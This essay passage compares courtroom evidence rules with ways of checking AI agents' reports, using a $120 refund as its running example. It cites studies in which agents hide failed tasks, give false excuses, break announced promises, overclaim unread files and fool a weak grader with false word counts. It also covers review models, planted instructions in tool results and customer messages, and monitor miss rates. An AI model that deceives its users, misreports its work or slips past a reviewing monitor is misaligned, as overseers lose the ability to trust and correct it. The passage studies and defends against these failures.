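Experiments on oaths usually leave out the penalty, so they measure only the effects of the reminder and the commitment. The largest, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* by Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, participants earned money by sorting items and then reported their income, which the researchers taxed at 35% for the Red Cross. Underreporting had no consequences. Without an oath, 31.3% of people were dishonest, compared with 18.5% of those who took the best oath.

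Only 10 of the 21 oaths had a clear effect, and experts failed to predict which would work best. The most effective oath was specific, promising honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Appeals to honour, trust or good character did little. Oaths also worked better when people took them just before reporting their income than at the start of the experiment.

Suppose a human clerk sent the refund reports, and the 5% that were false were all deliberate lies. If an oath reduced lies by the same proportion as in the tax game, about 3% of the reports would be false, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 19 to about 32. That is a useful gain from a one-sentence oath, but the oath would not reduce honest mistakes.

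A court's oath may also work less well than a voluntary promise. *Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying* (Ekström, Bjorvatn and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Norway and the United States. According to *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025), 7,200 people could win $100 by claiming they had guessed a dice roll correctly, and nobody recorded their guesses. About 28% lied. Actively promising to be truthful cut lying by 7 percentage points, but the promise had no effect when "Yes" was already selected. *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?* (Kingsuwankul, 2025) reports that compulsory oaths barely reduced lying when members of a group shared the proceeds.

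An oath's effect also depends on the kind of lie. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath led to 70% fewer lies that helped the liar at someone else's expense, but had no significant effect on lies that benefited both sides.

### Asking an agent to be honest

The simplest substitute for the oath's reminder is a line in the agent's instructions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) added "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to a competitive guessing game. Deception fell significantly in 8 of 18 models.

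More specific instructions have done better. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents files that they couldn't open or that didn't contain the answer, and counted how often the agents answered without mentioning the problem. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut that rate from 64% to 25% for one model, from 78% to 30% for another and from 83% to 50% for a third.

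Agents may still mislead others when honesty conflicts with keeping a secret and getting the task done. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had agents assign work in a simulated company. Two employees privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, who had harassed them. Their agents had to keep this secret while another agent pressed them for reasons. Of the 135 agents running on open models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but irrelevant one as the real one. One agent called its explanation "a mild protective white lie" and then posted it. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false, so a reminder not to lie might not have stopped them.

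Guo and colleagues also found that agents hid the problem more often when they had to answer in a fixed format. When the format was dropped, the share of agents that hid it fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Fixed fields otherwise make agents' reports of approvals easier to check, but the form should at least offer "I found no approval" and "I couldn't check" as answers.

The shop could ask the support agent to certify what it did, rather than that its report is true. Yang and colleagues recommend that coding agents' reports state only what their actions established. One agent in their sample tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin froze at the next attempt. For order 81, a good certificate might read, "I searched the approval system for order 81 at 10:02 and found no entry." This leaves less room for interpretation than "approved",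 and software can compare it with the log.

### Do agents keep their promises?

People keep promises partly because breaking them is uncomfortable, and it would be unwise to assume anything similar in a model. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games, where each player's intended move was announced publicly before the player acted. The models departed from the announcements in about 57% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without writing anything to suggest that they were breaking a promise. The study covered every combination of announcements, so some may have been promises that a model would never have chosen to make.

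In *When Agents Lie*, the same team (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models make their own announcements in repeated games. They found that a single model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as mere talk. If the shop's support agent and payments agent come from different developers, they may therefore give different weight to "I certify".

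An agent may also promise something it cannot do, a problem that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines. For example, a support agent without access to the approval system can promise to check it, but the promise is worthless even if the agent makes it in good faith.

### Training models to confess

Developers can train a model to admit what it did, which no court can do with a witness. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answered a request as usual. It then received a message requesting a confession, in which it had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, judge whether the answer had followed each one, and note any doubts. During training, a separate grader scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could lower the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test and admitted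 it kept the reward for cheating and earned another for the admission.

This resembles offering a witness immunity, which is nearly the opposite of perjury law. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might work. Suppose a false denial would fool the grader half the time. An honest admission earns more reward on average if the grader can verify it more than half the time, and a model that has cheated can usually point to exactly where it did so. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the grader by writing false word counts after the sentences in its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

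On average across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. The trial was small, and training seemed to make confessions worse on one test, about deliberately underperforming.

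Models trained to admit small things may also admit larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 examples to train models to admit factual errors. When questioned, the models then also admitted to hidden goals the researchers had given them, even when instructed to keep those goals secret.

Like an oath, a confession deals mainly with sincerity. For order 81, a confession could reveal that the support agent never looked for an approval, but it would be less useful if the agent had mistaken the customer's sentence for a note from the manager. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from models that were confused or hadn't noticed their mistake.

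### Who would pay for a false report?

A person who lies under oath risks punishment for perjury. The nearest penalty for an agent is to revoke its credentials, so that its messages no longer count. This protects the shop from the agent's next false report, but there is little reason to expect the threat to deter the agent. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about shared resources announced what they would do next. Even without permission to lie, they did something other than what they had announced 44% of the time. Giving them a memory of how their neighbours had behaved left the overall rate about the same, although it made outright betrayals, already rare, even rarer. A revoked agent can also return under a new name unless the shop controls who may register.

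The company that operates the agent is a better target, because it has money to lose and can change the agent. Suppose an outside company runs the support agent and agrees to repay every refund that the shop makes on a false report. With $120 refunds and the original error rate of 5%, this would cost the operator an average of $6 per report. The operator would then have a reason to adopt any safeguard that cost less than the losses it prevented. The agreement also covers honest mistakes, which perjury law doesn't. If the shop operates both agents, however, it would only be paying itself.

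Evidence law already admits some statements without relying on an oath. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party's employee about their work can be used against the party. The Advisory Committee explained that the party's responsibility justifies this and that no guarantee of trustworthiness is necessary. It isn't clear that courts would extend the rule to software, but a contract could make the operator answerable for its agent's reports in the same way.

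The contract should cover more than false statements. *Truth and Deception* (2026) points out that perjury laws can depend on whether a statement was literally false, regardless of whether it deceived anyone, while consumer protection laws also cover misleading omissions. In its economic model, raising the cost of lying makes the sender's message less biased but also less precise. People seem to respond similarly. In *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026) found that an oath greatly increased truth-telling, but that those who broke it were ambiguous rather than blatantly lying.

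Agents already mislead in both ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* sorted reports from agents that had left some of their assigned files unread. Three of the twelve models show how much the mixture varies:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
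| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |

A penalty that covered only false statements would apply to Claude Opus 5 far more often than to Grok 4.6, even though Grok 4.6 misled its user in a larger share of its incomplete reviews (76%, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5).

### When agents rate themselves

If there is no penalty for exaggerating, agents can get more work by overstating their quality. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated a system that gives each task to whichever agent claims the highest quality. Of ten agents, seven described themselves accurately and three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those three got all the work, and the average quality was 0.55. Choosing agents at random gave 0.68, and choosing by true quality gave 0.95.

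The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash varied both, along with the size of the group. Relying on the agents' claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly those where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated substantially. In a test with real Claude models on only ten tasks, choosing by claims also scored lower than choosing at random, averaging 8.9 out of 10 compared with 9.3.

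Prakash, not the agents, inflated the scores in these experiments, so the study shows what exaggeration does to a system that rewards it but not how common exaggeration is. If the shop sent refund requests to whichever support agent called itself most reliable, it could end up with the least reliable one. Prakash proposes labeling each score with its source, such as the agent itself, the system's measurements or an outside tester, and giving self-reported scores the least weight.

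### Measuring honesty in advance

The shop can test the support agent on many cases and count how often it misreports them. A court can hear about Maria's reputation for truthfulness, but it can't give her much the same test by showing her a thousand collisions. Testing is probably the best substitute for the oath, because it measures how often the agent makes false reports instead of trying to discourage them.

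Testers already measure cheating in a similar way. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another model reviews the full record of each test for such behaviour. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss some cases.

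An agent can cheat on a task and still report truthfully, as when a support agent bypasses the approval system and says so. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) looked at what agents reported after they had broken a rule, and found large differences between models. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. The shop needs to measure false reports separately because, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes, ordinary benchmarks give an agent that fails and claims success the same score as one that fails and admits it.

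It also has to measure them on tasks like its own, because honesty in one setting may not carry over to another. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when a file it was supposed to download didn't exist. When the file existed but the agent had no tool to download it, GPT-5 hid the failure 72.5% of the time. OpenAI had earlier reduced false claims in o3 by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of the file reviews they didn't complete, where the task was long but possible. Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

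The shop could therefore rerun its own past refund requests, as it would to estimate the likelihood ratio, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed. After deployment, it could check a random sample of the agent's reports against the approval system each week, which would also catch problems that the test cases missed.

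## Who screens the claims when no judge sits?

The shop can test how often the support agent makes false reports, but the payments agent still has to decide what to do with this report. In a jury trial, the judge and jury divide that work. Under Rule 104(a), as published by U.S. Courts, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. The jury then weighs the evidence the judge admits.

Suppose Maria's neighbour begins, "Maria told me the van..." The van driver's lawyer must promptly object and name hearsay as the ground. The judge can send the jury out while the lawyers argue. The judge may consider the neighbour's whole story when ruling, because only the evidence rules on privilege apply to that decision. Rule 103(d) requires the judge, as far as practicable, to keep inadmissible evidence from reaching the jury "by any means". If the judge admits the story only to show that Maria was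 conscious, either lawyer can have the judge tell the jury to use it for nothing else. An appeal court can correct a wrong ruling, though usually only if a lawyer objected at the time and the error affected a substantial right.

The payments agent has none of this. It reads the sentence about the finance manager as soon as it opens the request, so the sentence can influence the agent before any rule excludes it. Nobody objects, because the customer wants the money, the support agent's job is to close the ticket, and the shop, which would bear the loss, has no representative in the conversation. A court would also screen badly without an opponent, since it normally admits hearsay if no lawyer objects. The agent may pay within seconds, but the shop chose that speed, and a $120 refund could wait an hour.

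Mistakes are also harder to correct afterwards. An appeal court works from a transcript, but Srinivasan, in a blog post on legal liability for groups of agents, describes exchanges between agents as typically opaque, unlogged and difficult to reconstruct, and wants regulators to require a record of every handoff. Even with good logs, someone has to notice the mistake. Customers will complain when an agent refuses a genuine refund claim, but thieves won't report the false claims it pays, so a shop that learns only from complaints will conclude that its agent is too strict.

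### What happens across a million messages

A trial involves perhaps a few dozen witnesses, but agents make far more claims. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask each developer to approve or refuse dozens or hundreds of actions a day. One company described in the post gave the agent to all 550 of its employees. At 100 requests each per day, those employees would receive more than a million requests in 19 working days.

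Suppose a company's agents send one another a million messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, make false claims. A check that accepts 1.4% of false claims, as Ghosh's protocol did on its benchmark, would let through 140. A check that accepts 70.8%, the lowest rate among the six deployed protocols that Ghosh modelled, would let through 7,080. If each accepted false claim released a $120 refund, the company would lose $16,800 with the first check and $849,600 with the second. Real losses could differ a lot, because attackers choose which lies to send.

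The 990,000 true messages matter as well, since a check that holds up many of them will annoy customers and staff. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives rates for both kinds of mistake. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered whatever the first had blocked. Together they wrongly blocked only 0.4%, but they missed 17%. Applied to the million messages, those rates would give:

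| Check | False messages let through | True messages held up |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 660 | 84,150 |
| Both stages | 1,700 | 3,960 |

The rates come from programming, and the 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the table illustrates the trade-off better than it predicts the shop's results. Adding the second stage lets through about 77 more true messages for each extra false one. It is worth adding if blocking those 77 true messages would do more harm than acting on the false one.

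### How sure does the payments agent need to be?

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *G* the gain from acting on it if it is true. Acting brings *G* with probability *p* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its average result is

pG − (1 − p)L

Holding the payment brings nothing. Acting is therefore better when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

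p > L / (L + G)

For the refund on order 81, *L* is $120. If *G* is $5, for the customer's goodwill and the staff time that the shop saves by paying at once, the threshold is 120/125, or 96%. With even starting odds, the support agent's unsigned report makes approval 95% likely. This is just below the threshold, and paying on such reports would lose an average of $1.25 each. The manager's signed approval, at about 98%, is above the threshold, and paying on it would gain about $2.40 on average.

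The margin is small enough that a different guess about goodwill could change the result. If *G* were $7, the threshold would be 94.5% and the unsigned report would pass.

The same condition can be written in odds as *p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*. If the odds were even before the evidence arrived, the odds afterwards equal the likelihood ratio, so the largest loss worth risking is the ratio multiplied by *G*. With *G* at $5, the evidence from earlier examples would support these payments:

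| Evidence of approval | Likelihood ratio | Largest refund worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Report that an attacker can produce 90% of the time | 1.06 | $5 |
| Support agent's report, with no attacker | 19 | $95 |
| Manager's valid signature | 47.5 | $237 |
| Signatures from two of three managers | about 800 | about $4,000 |
| Entry in the approval system | 950 | $4,750 |

If the manager approves nine requests in ten, every limit is nine times as high, and the support agent's report alone would justify a refund of $855. If the manager approves one in ten, every limit falls to a ninth, and a valid signature would support only $26. The shop therefore needs to know the manager's approval rate before it sets any limit.

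The payments agent can also call the manager before deciding. Suppose the call would settle the question. For the unsigned report, calling is better than either paying or holding the refund if the call costs less than $4.75, because 95% of the time it secures the $5. For the signed approval, the call has to cost less than about $2.50, the average loss it prevents.

The formula also determines whether one stage of review or two is better, at least for Anthropic's rates. If the second stage frees 77 true messages for each extra false one, it is worth using as long as *L* is less than 77 times *G*, or about $385 here. If *L* is higher, the shop should use the stricter first stage alone and accept the delays.

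This reasoning assumes that the risk of each refund is independent of the others. If one flaw lets an attacker repeat a false claim a thousand times in an hour, a probability estimated from last month's claims is useless, and the losses come all at once. A daily limit on the total that the payments agent can send would contain the losses even if the agent accepted every false claim.

### When people have to approve everything

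The obvious substitute for the judge is a human who approves each payment. To test how well approval like this works, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code on a practice project and approve or refuse its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

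These figures imply that a tired person's approval is almost worthless as evidence that a command is safe. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. If the testers also approved 97% of safe commands, an approval was only 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (97 divided by 86.4). After 50 requests, the ratio would be about 1.02. If the finance manager worked through refunds this way, each signature would still be valid and count as permission, but it would hardly show that the manager had considered the refund. An attacker could exploit this by sending a bad refund late in the afternoon, when the manager is tired.

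Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a finance manager answers for the shop's money and would probably check more carefully. Real sessions showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

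Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but the gap suggests that the shop should show the manager a few refunds in detail instead of every refund in one line.

Filtering makes that possible. At one minute each, a million messages would take a person about eight years of full-time work. The two-stage check above would hold back about 12,260 messages, which would take five weeks to review. Two-thirds of those would be false, and a reviewer who finds a problem in two cases out of three has more reason to stay alert than one who finds a problem in one out of a hundred. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern safety researchers, and escalating every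 message would produce this failure.

One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets auto mode handle all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself before it goes out.

### A second model in the judge's place

The reviewing model in auto mode resembles a judge in one respect that matters for hearsay. It sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, because software first removes the agent's explanations and tool results. Anthropic says an agent's explanations could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. The software removes tool results because planted text usually arrives in them.

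Anthropic's engineers wrote and tested an exclusionary rule that keeps the agent's explanations and the tool results from the reviewer. The reviewer was worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions when it could see this material. The engineers suspect that the shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to sway the reviewer with its framing. This is some of the best support for the hearsay analogy, because it suggests that withholding second-hand statements can improve a model's decisions as well as a jury's.

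Exclusion can remove accurate information here, as excluding hearsay does in court. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. The shop would also have to choose carefully what its reviewer sees. Unlike Claude Code's user, who has authority over the work, the customer has no authority over refunds, so a reviewer for order 81 should see the manager's own messages and the requested payment. It should not see the customer's "your manager already okayed this", because that sentence misled the support agent.

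The reviewer let through 17% of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but then treated "approval-shaped evidence" as sufficient. This is Anthropic's term for a real sign of consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The equivalent mistake for order 81 would be to treat a message from the manager approving a replacement as approval of a refund. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

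Relays create a further weakness because, when an agent hands a task to a subagent, the agent's instruction replaces the user's message and everything the subagent does then looks authorized. Anthropic therefore reviews the task when the agent delegates it, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. A second review, when the subagent returns its results, only attaches a warning, and models don't reliably act on warnings about claims.

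Attack tests can make a reviewing model look better than it is. Trajectory Labs, a company, tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models with no reviewer was only 0.09%, so their own resistance explains nearly all of this result. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker imitate the user's messages and succeeded far more often against two of the same models, so resistance to one set of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to another. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by itself and found that it missed 12% of planted attacks. It missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

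### Gates, waiting and undoing

A gate checks the fiftieth request the same way as the first. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a gate stopped every request with an invalid proof. But a gate can check only what the shop has put into fixed fields. Ghosh acknowledges that a compromised agent can still ask for anything its permissions allow. If the manager has allowed refunds of up to $200 on order 81, the gate will approve a $200 refund even if the customer deserves nothing. The permission has to be narrow because no later step checks whether the refund makes sense.

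Waiting can make weak evidence adequate, but only if someone checks the claims in the meantime. Suppose the shop holds each refund for a day, and a manager reviewing the pending refunds catches half of the false reports. Of 500 reports, 475 were true and 25 false, so about 12 false ones remain and 97.4% of the remaining reports are true, which is above the 96% threshold. But customers dislike waiting. If the delay halves *G* to $2.50, the threshold rises to 98% and the reports are no longer reliable enough to act on.

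Making a payment reversible lowers *L* instead. If the shop could recover three-quarters of the money it paid by mistake, *L* would be $30, the threshold would drop to about 86%, and the unsigned report would pass easily. Claude Code already applies this idea. Edits to files inside a project skip the reviewing model because the user can inspect them and restore the old version. Money is harder to recover, but shop credit issued immediately, followed by cash a week later, would be easier to reverse than a bank transfer. Someone would still have to discover the mistake in time.

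Auto mode combines several of these measures. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the software ends the session. The shop could do the same with a payments agent that keeps retrying a refused refund. This catches repeated attempts, but a person never sees a false claim that passes the first time.

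### Is a jury trial the right comparison?

Most legal decisions are made without a jury, and many allow hearsay. Rule 1101(d) exempts grand juries, sentencing, bail decisions and the issuing of warrants from the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege. The lack of a judge may therefore matter less than it seems, because the law already has ways to act on second-hand claims that nobody has screened for a jury. Three examples are police tips, benefit hearings and letters of credit, and each suits a different message about order 81.

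#### Informants' tips

In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a couple named Gates of selling drugs, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). The letter predicted that the wife would drive to Florida on May 3 and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. Local police and federal drug agents checked parts of the story, and a judge then issued a warrant to search the couple's home and car.

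Lower courts had asked separately whether an informant was truthful and how the informant knew what was in the tip. The U.S. Supreme Court kept both considerations but let strength in one make up for weakness in the other. The judge only had to find a "fair probability" of evidence of a crime, and the Court gave significant weight to details the police had independently confirmed. The Court conceded that the letter's author might have learned the travel plans from a talkative neighbour or travel agent.

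The low standard makes sense because a search shows whether the tip was true. A wrongful search does real harm, but a tip isn't enough to convict anybody. The payments agent should likewise treat the support agent's unsigned report as a good reason to check the approval system, but not to send money.

Two parts of *Gates* would mislead the shop if it copied them. The payments agent may confirm that order 81 exists, that it cost $120 and that the customer complained yesterday, but a dishonest customer would know all this too, so none of it supports the claim about the manager. An informant with a record of telling the truth can also sometimes be excused from explaining how they know something, because police may have no way to find out. But the support agent's log usually shows whether it opened the approval system, so the agent's good record shouldn't make up for a missing entry that anyone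 could have looked for.

#### Hearings that weigh hearsay

Pedro Perales, a truck driver in San Antonio, hurt his back in 1965 and applied for disability benefits. His own doctor testified at the hearing that he was permanently disabled. Five doctors had written reports that went against him, but none of them appeared. His lawyer objected that the reports were hearsay, but the hearing examiner admitted them, relied on them and refused the benefits.

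In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that such reports could be enough to support a refusal. The doctors had examined Perales themselves and had no stake in the result. Their reports described routine tests in detail, and specialists in different fields had independently reached consistent conclusions. Most important for agents, Perales knew who the doctors were and could have summoned them for questioning, but hadn't asked to. The Court also mentioned the cost of calling doctors to more than 20,000 hearings a year, though it didn't treat this as decisive. The dissenters thought that cross-examination was essential in such cases and that contested hearsay shouldn't defeat a claim by itself.

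This is the best model for the warehouse worker's report that an item came back damaged. A shop can't hold a hearing for each parcel, but the payments agent can reasonably weigh the report if the worker inspected the item, gains nothing from the refund and will answer a question before the agent issues it. Three agents that repeat the worker's note wouldn't be like the five doctors, who had each examined the patient.

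*Perales* also depended on a person with a strong reason to challenge the reports. Perales had notice, a lawyer and access to the file. For order 81, nobody has such a reason unless the payments agent refuses to pay, in which case the customer would complain. When the agent is about to pay, the shop has to supply a challenger, such as a second agent whose only task is to look for grounds to refuse. The dissenters' worry applies more strongly if the second agent can't question the worker.

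#### Banks that pay on documents

In a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as an invoice and a shipping record. The bank doesn't investigate the sale. Under the West Virginia Code's *§46-5-108. Issuer's rights and obligations*, which follows a model law used across the United States, the bank must pay if the presentation appears "on its face strictly to comply" with the letter's terms, and must normally refuse if it doesn't. There is an exception for fraud and forgery. According to an official comment printed in the D.C. Code, the time and place of presentation must also comply strictly. It doesn't matter whether the seller has broken the underlying contract (LexisNexis, 2019).

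A gate that pays on the manager's signed approval works in almost the same way. It compares the approval's fields with the requested payment but does not check whether the approval was wise. Buyers accept this limit because they choose the documents in advance. A buyer worried about quality can require an inspection certificate, and a shop worried about false returns can require the warehouse's signed record as well as the manager's approval.

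Banks also have a financial reason to read carefully. According to the New York Uniform Commercial Code's *UCC § 5-108. Issuer's rights and obligations*, a bank that pays despite visible discrepancies can't recover the money by arguing that it missed them. If it pays on a forged signature of the seller, it must still meet its obligation. If another company runs the payments agent, the shop could write similar terms into the contract. A bank has up to seven business days to examine the documents, while software can compare the fields in milliseconds, so checking this kind of message adds little delay.

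A single refund may need all three methods. Suppose the manager signs an approval for order 81 on condition that the item came back damaged, and the support agent reports that it did. The gate can check the signed approval as a bank would. The payments agent treats the support agent's report as a tip and asks the warehouse. It then weighs the warehouse worker's judgment, and for a $120 refund it must end up at least 96% sure.
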